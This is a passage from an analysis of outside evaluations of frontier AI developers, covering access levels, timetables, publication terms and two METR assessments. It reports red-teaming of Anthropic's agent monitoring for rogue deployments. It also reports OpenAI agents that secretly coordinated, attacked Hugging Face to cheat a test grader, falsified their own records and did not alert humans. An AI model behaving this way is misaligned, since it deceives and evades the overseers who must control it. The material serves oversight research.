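Brundage and colleagues estimated, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January, they considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being.

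An assessment does not rank high on this scale just because the evaluator works in the developer's offices. If the evaluator spends a few weeks there testing one system and accepts the company's attestations about everything else, the assessment is much closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-3.

The category names are used less consistently than the tables suggest. In January Charnock and colleagues classed raw chain of thought as black-box access, at AL1. A taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, adopted the same three levels but put raw chain of thought at AL2 (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Apollo's case for "white-box" access includes fine-tuning, which the January paper counts as grey-box. If a contract promises only "grey-box access", the two sides can disagree later about what that covers, so the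 contract should list each kind of access included.

### Desks, laptops and secure rooms

Amodei's promise of a desk, a badge and a company computer covers the basics. Evaluators who sit near the teams they are assessing can ask a question or follow up a remark without arranging a call. The badge determines which parts of the building they can enter and whether they have to wait for someone to let them in.

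The company-managed laptop matters most for security. The developer chooses its software, requires a second form of identification at login and limits the user to particular systems. The developer can also log what the evaluator opens, look for unusual activity and cut off access quickly. Because the work stays on the company's equipment, the evaluator does not need to keep sensitive files on an outside network.

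Developers can require evaluators to view their most sensitive material in a secure room where personal phones and computers are not allowed. American facilities for highly classified intelligence have such a rule, and cleared staff there constantly escort visitors who lack clearance. In patent lawsuits, experts may read the other side's source code only on a secured computer at the offices of that side's lawyers. They cannot take copies, and someone logs every inspection.

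A developer also has to decide what evaluators may take away. It can ban copies, check files before evaluators remove them, or have a third party hold their notes in escrow. Research centres that hold confidential health data already screen results before researchers can take them out. Strict limits on removal can make it easier for a developer to grant generous access on site, because letting someone read a document is less risky if they cannot take it away.

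### Inspectors at banks and nuclear sites

*Embedded Assessments* describes the terms on which inspectors work in other industries. A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank must give the inspectors a lockable office with individual workstations and read-only access to relevant systems. The American regulator of national banks keeps staff continuously on site at institutions with assets above $500 billion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

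The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, works under tighter limits. Its safeguards inspectors visit agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and state representatives may accompany them. The state must also approve each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets.

These examples show that organisations with serious secrets can let outsiders in. They are weaker evidence that a voluntary arrangement will give evaluators enough access, since bank and nuclear regulators can rely on the law when a company refuses, while AI evaluators usually have only a contract. A developer that wanted to restrict an assessment could also use terms like the IAEA's, because inspectors who visit only agreed points are unlikely to find a problem elsewhere.

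### Whether working on site is safer

The developers' security objection is serious. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts for the RUSI report, which Google supported, and identified seven security risks from outside access. Four are deliberate attacks on the model: stealing it, learning enough about its training to build a similar one, tampering with it, and bypassing its safeguards. The fifth is accidental exposure. The last two are stolen credentials and access that remains active after a project ends, and either can make the other risks worse.

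Outside access has led to data theft and a model leak in settings other than frontier AI evaluations. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens for an outside chatbot connected to Salesforce customers' systems and used them to take large amounts of data. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

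Hurel and colleagues also point out that someone with only a model's outputs can query it systematically and train an imitation. They therefore reject the idea that black-box access is safe and white-box access dangerous. A developer that limits evaluators to an API does not remove the risk of imitation.

In *Embedded Assessments*, Charnock and colleagues cite these risks as a reason for working on site. A remote evaluator often needs credentials that work over the internet, and an attacker who breaks into the evaluator's network may be able to use them. Leaked keys can stay valid for months. On site, the developer can give an evaluator deeper access through equipment the developer controls. Working on site also improves the assessment, because the evaluator examines the live systems and can ask the people who run them about anything unexpected.

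This reasoning is sound for stolen credentials and data, but evaluators in an office may also overhear conversations and see projects that no remote user would encounter. A developer can also make remote access safer by offering some white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on its servers. Brundage and colleagues describe trials by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute of secure enclaves, protected hardware in which an evaluator can run tests without either side exposing its secrets to the other. So far these trials have involved only small systems that were not in commercial use. A well-protected remote connection may be enough for tests of a model alone. The case for working on site is strongest when evaluators need to examine live monitoring, source code and how staff use them.

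### Parity with the developer's own risk staff

Under parity, evaluators have the same default access as internal risk staff or senior alignment researchers, the comparison groups that Charnock and colleagues propose. If the company's risk staff can open a document, query a model or question an engineer, the evaluator can too.

Comparing an evaluator's access with that of a company team can give quite different results depending on the team chosen. A risk analyst might work mainly from reports, while an alignment researcher runs experiments on unreleased models. A contract that named the team and listed its permissions would let both sides check whether the evaluator had the same ones. They could also take ten documents the team used in its last assessment and count how many the evaluator can open without special approval.

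Evaluators will sometimes need more than the default access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that they receive any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. Confidentiality alone is too general a reason, since most of what an embedded evaluator reads is confidential. The presence of a customer's private data in a file is a specific reason, but the developer could often remove the data and share the rest of the file.

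The contract also needs a procedure for new access requests, because nobody can predict everything an assessment will require. Brundage and colleagues want access disputes to go quickly to independent mediation so that they do not delay the work. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they say, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow. Readers can draw the same inference only if the evaluator is allowed to publish the refusal.

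Apollo Research applies parity to methods. If the developer's own evaluators used a certain kind of access, outside evaluators should get something functionally equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Compliance is easier to check from outside when a system card describes the methods that internal teams used.

Parity still leaves an evaluator without board minutes or training data if the company withholds them from its own risk staff. AAL-3 avoids this problem by giving auditors authority to examine any system, process or decision. Evaluators with equal permissions also need time with long-serving staff, who know which records are out of date and whom to ask about them.

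### Secrets, staff time and supervision

Developers also worry that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry valuable but undocumented knowledge between them, such as an engineer's approach to improving an agent. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators physically away from unrelated projects and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

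An employee usually works for one developer at a time, whereas an evaluation organisation may assess several in the same month, so a waiting period for job changes does not address this overlap. A better precedent is the "clean team" in company mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions in which they could misuse it. An evaluation organisation could assign different people to competing developers, although the small supply of experts makes this difficult.

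Assessments also take up staff time. Security teams have to vet evaluators and set up their access, engineers have to answer questions, and lawyers may need to review documents before anyone shares them. Much of this resembles taking on a new employee, and a standard contract and a single liaison would reduce it. The remaining work gives a developer little reason to refuse access altogether. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to be heavier for evaluators, because few organisations can do assessments and those that can may have to take staff away from other research.

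Supervision is harder to get right, because the controls that protect secrets can also obstruct an assessment. Escorting evaluators in a room that contains model weights is reasonable, but having an escort at every interview is likely to make staff less candid, especially if the escort reports to the interviewee's manager. Least-privilege access, which limits users to what their task requires, is compatible with parity if the evaluators' task is as broad as the internal risk team's. If evaluators have to use the original plan to justify each new file they request, they will struggle to pursue anything the plan did not anticipate.

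The proposals conflict more directly over logging. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers monitor evaluators' activity to keep it within the agreed scope. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests, so that it cannot prepare for them. A developer could meet both concerns by having a separate security team keep the logs and barring the team under assessment from reading them until the tests are over. Otherwise, engineers could see which system the evaluator was examining and fix it before the test.

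Controls on evaluators' notes need a similar limit. A developer has good reason to check that an evaluator is not taking source code or customer data away. But if it can withhold any note, it can remove the evidence for an unfavourable finding before the evaluator writes the report. Holding the notes in escrow can prevent this if the evaluator has a right to retrieve them and the developer can object only to particular kinds of sensitive information.

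## How scope, notice and time can prevent a finding from being made

Evaluators with good access to a company can still miss a problem because of limits on their work. Before testing starts, the developer decides or negotiates which questions they may ask, which version of the model they get, how much notice they get, how many days and how much computing power they can use, and whether they may keep investigating if they find something.

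Developers have ordinary reasons for limiting outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member companies, treats outside assessments as a supplement to the companies' own. It leaves developers to choose the timing and depth of outside assessments according to when the tests are most likely to be informative. This is sensible, since testing a half-built safeguard may waste everyone's time, but it makes the developer the judge of which tests are worth doing.

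### The questions and the model version

Charnock and colleagues recommend that an embedded assessment cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. A scope that follows product launches misses any model a company builds purely for its own use, because no release ever triggers an outside evaluation of it.

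A scope is harder to narrow when it lists questions rather than systems. An evaluator who is only allowed to "test monitor A" can't look beyond that monitor, but one who is allowed to ask whether an agent could do serious harm unnoticed can examine any system that bears on the answer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes that question, along with whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. Because METR has published its questions, readers can compare them with the scope of any later METR assessment and see which are missing.

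The evaluator also has to trust the developer about which model it is testing. OpenAI gave SecureBio several checkpoints during one assessment. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate" and for a helpful-only version of it. The wording is careful because SecureBio could not guarantee that customers would get this model. SecureBio's report on another OpenAI model gives scores by checkpoint, so readers can at least see which version scored 52.0% on SecureBio's 322-question virology test.

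If training continues after the evaluators finish, their report may describe a model nobody uses. A contract can require the developer to state in writing whether the released model is the one the evaluators tested, list any later changes, and allow a new test if the changes are substantial.

### Notice and working days

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. He expects the shortage of time to get worse. If he meant calendar days, even 14 days includes only ten working days, and evaluators have to find staff and prepare tests in that time.

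Readers can compare such a timetable with the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets "minimum operating conditions" for an evaluation. The standard includes a list of questions about the conditions under which the evaluators worked and about their conflicts of interest. Its guidance is that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, the same minimum that Charnock and colleagues proposed for AL1.

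Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1 voluntarily. In every model assessment, SecureBio follows its own principles, which expand on the standard. It accepts no funding that depends on the results, discloses conflicts of interest, chooses its own methods and controls the write-up. The developer may flag confidential business information.

Despite these principles, SecureBio did not get enough time with GPT-6 Astra. According to its disclosure, as reported by NPR, OpenAI agreed to an evaluation period of five business days before release, a quarter of what AEF-1 says is often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with "4 business days (6 calendar days)". Although it controlled its methods and its report, it did not have time to run some tests and so could not report on them.

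The disclosure gives readers reason to be cautious about what the assessment did not find, but it doesn't show that SecureBio missed anything, and four days may have been enough for the questions it kept. Still, AEF-1 was a weak minimum standard here, because the evaluation went ahead in a fifth of the recommended time. The standard's practical effect was that SecureBio publicly disclosed the shortfall.

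The invented example from earlier gives a rough idea of how much losing days weakens an evaluation. Suppose that evaluators with 20 days catch 80% of flawed models, and that each day they have the same chance of finding a flaw they have not yet found. As before, 20% of models are flawed and 10% of sound models get an unfavourable report by mistake.

| Business days | Flawed models caught | Chance of a flaw after a favourable report |
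|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 55% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 33% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 28% | 16.8% |

After four days, a favourable report lowers the chance of a flaw by only about three percentage points from the original 20%. Real evaluators probably run their most promising tests first, which would make the early days more valuable than the table assumes. But they also spend early days on set-up. If getting accounts and tools to work takes the first two days of any evaluation, and a 20-day evaluation still catches 80% of flawed models, cutting an evaluation from five days to four lowers the share caught from 24% to 16%.

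A contract can set a minimum number of business days, count them from when the access works, and add back any lost to technical faults. It also needs to cover what happens if the developer releases the model early. The evaluator could keep its access and finish the work after release, but customers would already be using a model that had not been fully assessed.

Developers can fairly reply that 20 business days is a long time in this industry. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so a 20-business-day test of the first model begun at launch would still have been running when the second came out. Starting on earlier checkpoints would help if the evaluator could repeat its most important tests on the final version.

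### Computing budgets and extensions

An evaluator may miss a rare behaviour unless it can run the model many times. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator limited to 100 runs has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 3,000 runs, that chance falls to 5%. An agent that works for hours on each task uses far more computing than a model answering a question, so a budget that is ample for a questionnaire may cover only a handful of agent tests. The contract should therefore set the budget to suit the planned tests, and the evaluator should publish how many runs it made. Charnock and colleagues also list high rate limits, which let an evaluator send requests quickly, among the things developers could provide. Without them, the evaluator may run out of time before it has used its budget.

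Surprises near the end of an assessment are the most likely to need extra time. OpenAI agreed to extend METR and Redwood Research's visit from two days to six, but when an extension needs the developer's agreement, evaluators depend on its goodwill just when they have found something awkward. A contract could instead let them extend the work by a set amount, such as half the original period, if they state in writing what they still need to examine. The developer could refuse only for a specific reason, such as a security emergency.

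Evaluators can avoid the developer's limits by testing a model after release. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports and produced three of them without company involvement. All three covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone can download, and no developer chose the questions or the deadline. But the public is already exposed to a model by the time it is tested this way, and the evaluator learns little about how the developer uses it internally.

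### What each timetable leaves unseen

Charnock and colleagues compare three possible durations for an embedded assessment and four ways of deciding when it takes place. The table lists the main blind spot of each and a contract term that would reduce it.

| Arrangement | What evaluators may not see | Term that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Questions still open on the last day; later changes | Extension on request |
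| Flexible period | Changes after the review closes | Written completion criteria and a date for the next review |
| Continuous | Areas outside the scope; faults they have grown used to | Regular review by colleagues who are not embedded |
| Ad hoc | Periods when the developer expects bad results and invites nobody | A commitment to repeat the review |
| Periodic | Ordinary practice, if staff prepare for the visit; brief problems between visits | Occasional spot checks and access to old logs |
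| Event-triggered | Events the developer misses or doesn't report | Precise triggers and direct access to the incident log |
| Unannounced | Systems and staff not available at short notice | Vetting and equipment arranged in advance |

A fixed period lets both sides plan, which may make a cautious developer more willing to take part. It also gives evaluators a reason to ignore an unexpected lead that would keep them from finishing the planned tests. A flexible assessment runs until the evaluators have met agreed criteria, for instance by answering each question to a stated level of confidence, but it can be hard to settle who decides whether the criteria have been met. Charnock and colleagues mention a maximum length, or a rule that both sides must agree to an extension, as ways to stop the commitment from becoming open-ended. Requiring both sides to agree gives the developer a veto over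 extensions, so a maximum length is safer for the evaluator.

Regular visits can miss short-lived faults. Suppose evaluators spend three weeks at a company every quarter, and a monitoring fault begins at a random time and lasts four weeks. Even if they notice every fault present during a visit, they will miss 46% of such faults, unless old logs reveal them. A predictable schedule also gives staff time to tidy up documents before the evaluators arrive.

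Using specific events to trigger evaluations, such as a jump in a model's abilities or a change in agents' permissions, means that scarce evaluators are used when they are most needed. Many of these events are visible only inside the company, so evaluators depend on the developer to recognise and report them. Spot checks avoid this dependence, and inspectors in food and drug manufacturing use them routinely. But they are hard to arrange at an AI company that must first vet visitors and give them laptops, and they add little when the evidence would be hard to alter before an announced visit.

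Charnock and colleagues conclude that continuous assessment is probably already justified because developers frequently change their models, tools and monitoring. Evaluators who stay at a company can investigate an incident at once and check whether a fix still works months later. But continuous assessment requires more staff from both the evaluator and the developer, and evaluators who work beside the same engineers may grow reluctant to criticise them. Until evaluators have the capacity for it, the paper suggests regular reviews of flexible length, with follow-up after major events, as a stopgap. On this reasoning, Anthropic's promise of ongoing access is considerably more valuable than a series of separate projects, provided that its scope can expand as the company's systems do.

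### Publishing what the developer refused

These terms will not cover every request, so readers of the final report also need to know what the developer refused. The evaluator could publish a list of its requests, giving the date and purpose of each, the developer's answer and reason, and the evaluator's view of how any refusal affected its conclusions. The list should cover requests for more days, computing and model versions as well as for documents and systems, including requests the developer granted too late to be useful.

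A developer might object that a list of refused requests would reveal secrets or make a reasonable refusal look like a cover-up. Describing a system by its general function would usually protect the secrets. The second objection is more serious, because an evaluator could pad the list with extravagant requests, but stating the purpose of each request lets readers judge whether it was reasonable. The list also omits requests that the evaluator never made because it expected a refusal. If the evaluator publishes its preferred scope before negotiations begin, readers can see what it gave up.

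Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power", and evaluators can mostly only choose which terms to accept. An evaluator that insists on 20 days may get no access at all. Reporting refusals would burden the developer less than granting every request, so evaluators may find that term easier to win.

### When a government withdraws access

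A developer may also lose the freedom to grant access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

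Later that month, according to ITPro, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Accounts differ on whether the request explains the Mythos decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but British officials had earlier spoken of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

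The block did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that Britain would keep its early access. Asked how durable the arrangement was, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Even with access restored, Britain can no longer test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

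The US government had interrupted access before. In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. In response, a University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts.

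That advice fits the AISI case, since a developer is unlikely to defy its own government to honour an agreement with an evaluator. Even a rule that American authorities test first can shorten the time AISI has to test. If a developer allows ten business days before release and the Americans take six, AISI has four. A contract can still require the developer to tell the evaluator immediately when a government intervenes, and allow the evaluator to publish the date its access stopped and, where the law permits, who ordered the stop.

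## Two on-site assessments completed in 2026

By September 2026, outside evaluators had completed two on-site assessments at frontier developers, both led by METR. Charnock and colleagues describe the one at Anthropic as a pilot and the one at OpenAI as a targeted investigation of an incident. Both were short and narrow, and each developer had some say over what the public could read.

### METR at Anthropic

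David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic red-teaming the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, meaning he attacked those systems to find their weaknesses. According to Wiblin (2026), Rein had to imagine he was an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and work out how to start a "rogue deployment", in which an AI runs without the company's knowledge or permission. METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes his access to the relevant systems and information as substantial. Anthropic's staff answered his questions and gave him feedback throughout.

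Rein tested only some of the monitoring and security systems. METR's post does not say who chose which ones or whether Anthropic refused any of his requests, so readers cannot judge how much he left unexamined. He also worked alone, and a second red-teamer might have found different problems.

He found several previously unknown gaps in the monitoring, and Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours of its discovery. He judged that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but would not catch all of them.

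The models of early March were poor at planning such attacks. Rein collected 16 good and 16 bad ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls and asked models to tell them apart. The best model scored 59% (19 out of 32), and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. A human researcher in the field scored about 90% on 12 of the questions. METR also points out that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been reading his notes, the way they can read a model's written reasoning.

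These limits probably explain why METR wrote in March that none of the gaps severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, even though Rein called one of them "a pretty severe vulnerability". Both can be true if models can't exploit the gap. But Rein also wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on models not knowing how it worked. A more capable or better-informed model would weaken that protection, so the reassuring part of his conclusion applies to the models of early March and could soon be out of date.

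METR gave Rein's 26-page report to Anthropic and shared a redacted version with only some of its own staff. The public got a short post in late March that mentioned the gaps and gave METR's reassuring verdict on them, with almost no supporting detail. Nearly two months later, in May, METR published Rein's main findings at length, including his criticisms.

There may have been good reasons to wait. Anthropic had patched only some of the gaps by the time of the March post, and details of a monitoring system can help a model evade it if they end up in its training data. But METR published the criticisms in May, which shows that a developer can let an evaluator describe weaknesses in its safeguards frankly after a delay.

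Rein expected that improvements already under way at Anthropic would make his main attack scenario unlikely. He left before the company finished them, so he could not assess whether they worked.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Rein's findings became part of METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March and is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, with access to their chain of thought, and reviewed non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. Only Anthropic's part included an on-site test.

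METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, summarises the conclusions. Internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not hide a large one if the company actively investigated, or keep one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

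METR wrote a private report for each company as well as the public report on all four. According to METR's announcement, copied in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could then approve what non-public evidence the public report included. Because this power covered evidence rather than conclusions, METR could still publish a general conclusion that was unwelcome to all four companies. But a conclusion is less persuasive without its evidence, and a company that approved very little could look safer than one that approved a lot.

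Anthropic ran a similar risk by inviting Rein to test its monitoring. The public can now read detailed criticism of that monitoring, based on three weeks of attacks that none of the other three companies had faced. Wiblin warns his audience not to conclude that Anthropic is uniquely vulnerable, since it was simply the first company to invite an outsider to test its systems. Charnock and colleagues worry more generally that, while assessments remain voluntary, companies that take part face reputational and legal risks that others avoid.

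### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run its models.

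On 28 July METR published a post on how outsiders could investigate incidents like this one and which questions a thorough investigation should answer. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled questions from the post, such as which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

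The agreement left out three other topics from METR's post:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it.

The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. For the training question, METR had wanted investigators to be able to search training data with AI classifiers and count similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

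OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The end date made sense for the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents lost access to its systems on 13 July. But OpenAI had said in a public talk that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could therefore explain the attack in detail but not establish how unusual it was. They made this limit clear by publishing the seven questions and the list of exclusions.

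### Two days that became six

The investigators had planned one two-day visit. They could not directly access OpenAI's data systems or query the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers too. If so, the company met the standard of parity with internal staff on this point, but the investigators still lacked the most direct way to test the model's behaviour. They could question nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, use another OpenAI model for their analysis, and request data.

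| Visit | Data available by the end | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 agent transcripts; 1.2 million message-board entries, which arrived late on the last day | Little time to study the entries; doubts about how OpenAI had selected the transcripts |
| 5–6 August | The same data, with faster processing | Most of the transcripts related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI found with a simple search | A small share of the agents' activity |

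During the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in their set. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. After OpenAI supplied the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and linked another six to a particular agent.

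The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators first learned on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this, and a report published after the second visit would have omitted it.

OpenAI did not provide the fuller data when the investigators first asked for it. On 3 August, the investigators sent a proposal for broader datasets, but said they were happy to continue with what they had if their report could clearly describe the limitations. OpenAI chose that option, saying it would need substantial extra time to collect the rest. The investigators then wrote in their next draft that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back to see a more complete set.

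The investigators say the third visit was meant to address the gaps they had noted in the draft. Their freedom to publish those gaps probably helped them get the data, since without it OpenAI would have had to accept a report that drew attention to its missing transcripts. OpenAI had also been reconstructing the incident, so it may simply have had more to share by then.

### What the investigators concluded

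About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for information about the software that scored their test, so that they could cheat it. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

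OpenAI had added a question about whether the test itself contributed, and they found that it did. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The test is partly to blame, but a developer cannot assume its agents will never meet an impossible task in ordinary use.

The investigators could not have read all the evidence themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators caught these mistakes and expect others remain.

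GPT-5.6 Sol's own behaviour was also under investigation, since it had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing and could make their deception sound more innocent than it was. They noticed no deliberate lies from Sol but were not confident they would have detected any. Using another company's model for part of the work would have let them compare its findings with Sol's, but OpenAI would have had to let the transcripts leave its systems or bring a competitor's model into those systems.

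### OpenAI's influence on the text

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Almost all their evidence came from inside OpenAI, so the company could have removed most of the report. It chose not to, and the published version contains a great deal that is embarrassing to OpenAI.

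The investigators wrote their first draft partly on site, and OpenAI sent it to their own accounts the morning after they left. From 1 to 21 August they submitted six versions, and OpenAI responded with four rounds of comments, some of which included redactions. They had to leave the underlying data behind and could not check some details they added between visits or after the last one. In one case they had to say they were not confident they had reconstructed a message correctly.

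The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context on how the unreleased model was trained and used, which is relevant to the first of the seven questions.

The investigators calculated that system resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time on the message board, but they believe the loss of actual activity was smaller, around 3 to 4%. OpenAI redacted their reasons for the lower estimate, so readers cannot check it. The difference is unlikely to affect the main conclusions.

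The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This rules out important cuts that readers don't know about. The marked cuts may still be important, so readers have to consider them one by one. For some, including those about system resets, the investigators say the missing details were not material.

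OpenAI's other comments are harder to assess because the resulting edits are unmarked. In response to these comments, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They made the edits themselves and stand by their substantive claims. But they disclose in a footnote that they were aware the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This affected judgement calls they made in drafting, editing and redacting, but they do not identify which ones.

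This admission calls for more caution about the report's reassuring findings than about its unfavourable ones. Investigators who fear losing future invitations have a reason to soften their criticism and none to exaggerate it, so the unfavourable findings, such as the 700 attackers and the falsified records, are if anything more credible. One reassuring finding is that agents very rarely seemed to reason about hiding their actions from humans. That conclusion depended on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose errors may also have favoured reassuring conclusions, and the investigators say the searches could have missed stronger examples.

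The investigators' report came out on 26 August, ten days after the last visit and on the same day as OpenAI's own. OpenAI had read several drafts of the investigators' report, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's and had no mandate to check its claims. That week Cotra also published a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the incident a major warning shot. So the investigators could at least publish their own opinions outside the text OpenAI had reviewed.

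### Evidence from two invitations

The two assessments took a similar amount of on-site work. Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic, or 15 working days, and three investigators spent six days each at OpenAI, or 18 in total. The results depended more on what each developer provided. Rein could attack live systems, while the investigators at OpenAI worked from records the company had collected for them and spent much of their time finding out what was missing. The report on OpenAI was also published much faster. The incident there was already news, so a long delay would have been conspicuous, whereas nobody outside Anthropic was waiting for the results of a routine test.

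Both developers chose to invite METR, which was already working with them. Their treatment of METR is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat an evaluator they did not know, and Anthropic has since said it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. Developers that would have imposed harsher terms may never have invited anyone. If an evaluator had rejected such terms, or a developer had cancelled an assessment partway through, the public might not have heard about it.

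Neither published account describes a finding that the evaluator wanted to publish and the developer refused to release. There may have been none, or the two sides may have settled their disagreements privately. Either way, the two cases cannot show whether the contracts would have protected an evaluator in an open dispute.

A further METR review at Anthropic could allow a closer comparison. In July, when Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models during cybersecurity evaluations, it said it was working with METR on an independent review and planned to release a redacted transcript, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic had done its own review with Irregular, its partner in the evaluations, so METR, which had no part in them, would add some independence. If METR publishes its findings and the terms of its access, readers will be able to compare how two developers treated the same evaluator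 after similar incidents.

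## The publication clause

A publication clause determines who may publish what, when and with whose permission. If METR and OpenAI had disagreed about whether to make a finding public, the outcome would have depended on the publication clause in their agreement. Evaluators normally sign a confidentiality agreement before a developer gives them access, so without a publication clause they usually cannot publish anything they learned.

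### From no disclosure to editorial control

The most restrictive clause bars the evaluator from publishing anything, including the fact that it carried out an assessment. The developer receives the findings privately and may still fix any problems they reveal, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, it faces no public pressure to do so.

Under an approval clause, the evaluator may publish only a text that the developer has approved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this as the company's practice and says it is meant to protect confidentiality and check facts. A contract excerpt quoted in the paper lets evaluators use their work for research and publication if, among other conditions, it is "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing prior to any publication". The excerpt sets no deadline for an answer and lists no grounds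 for refusal, so its wording would let OpenAI delay or block publication for reasons other than confidentiality and accuracy.

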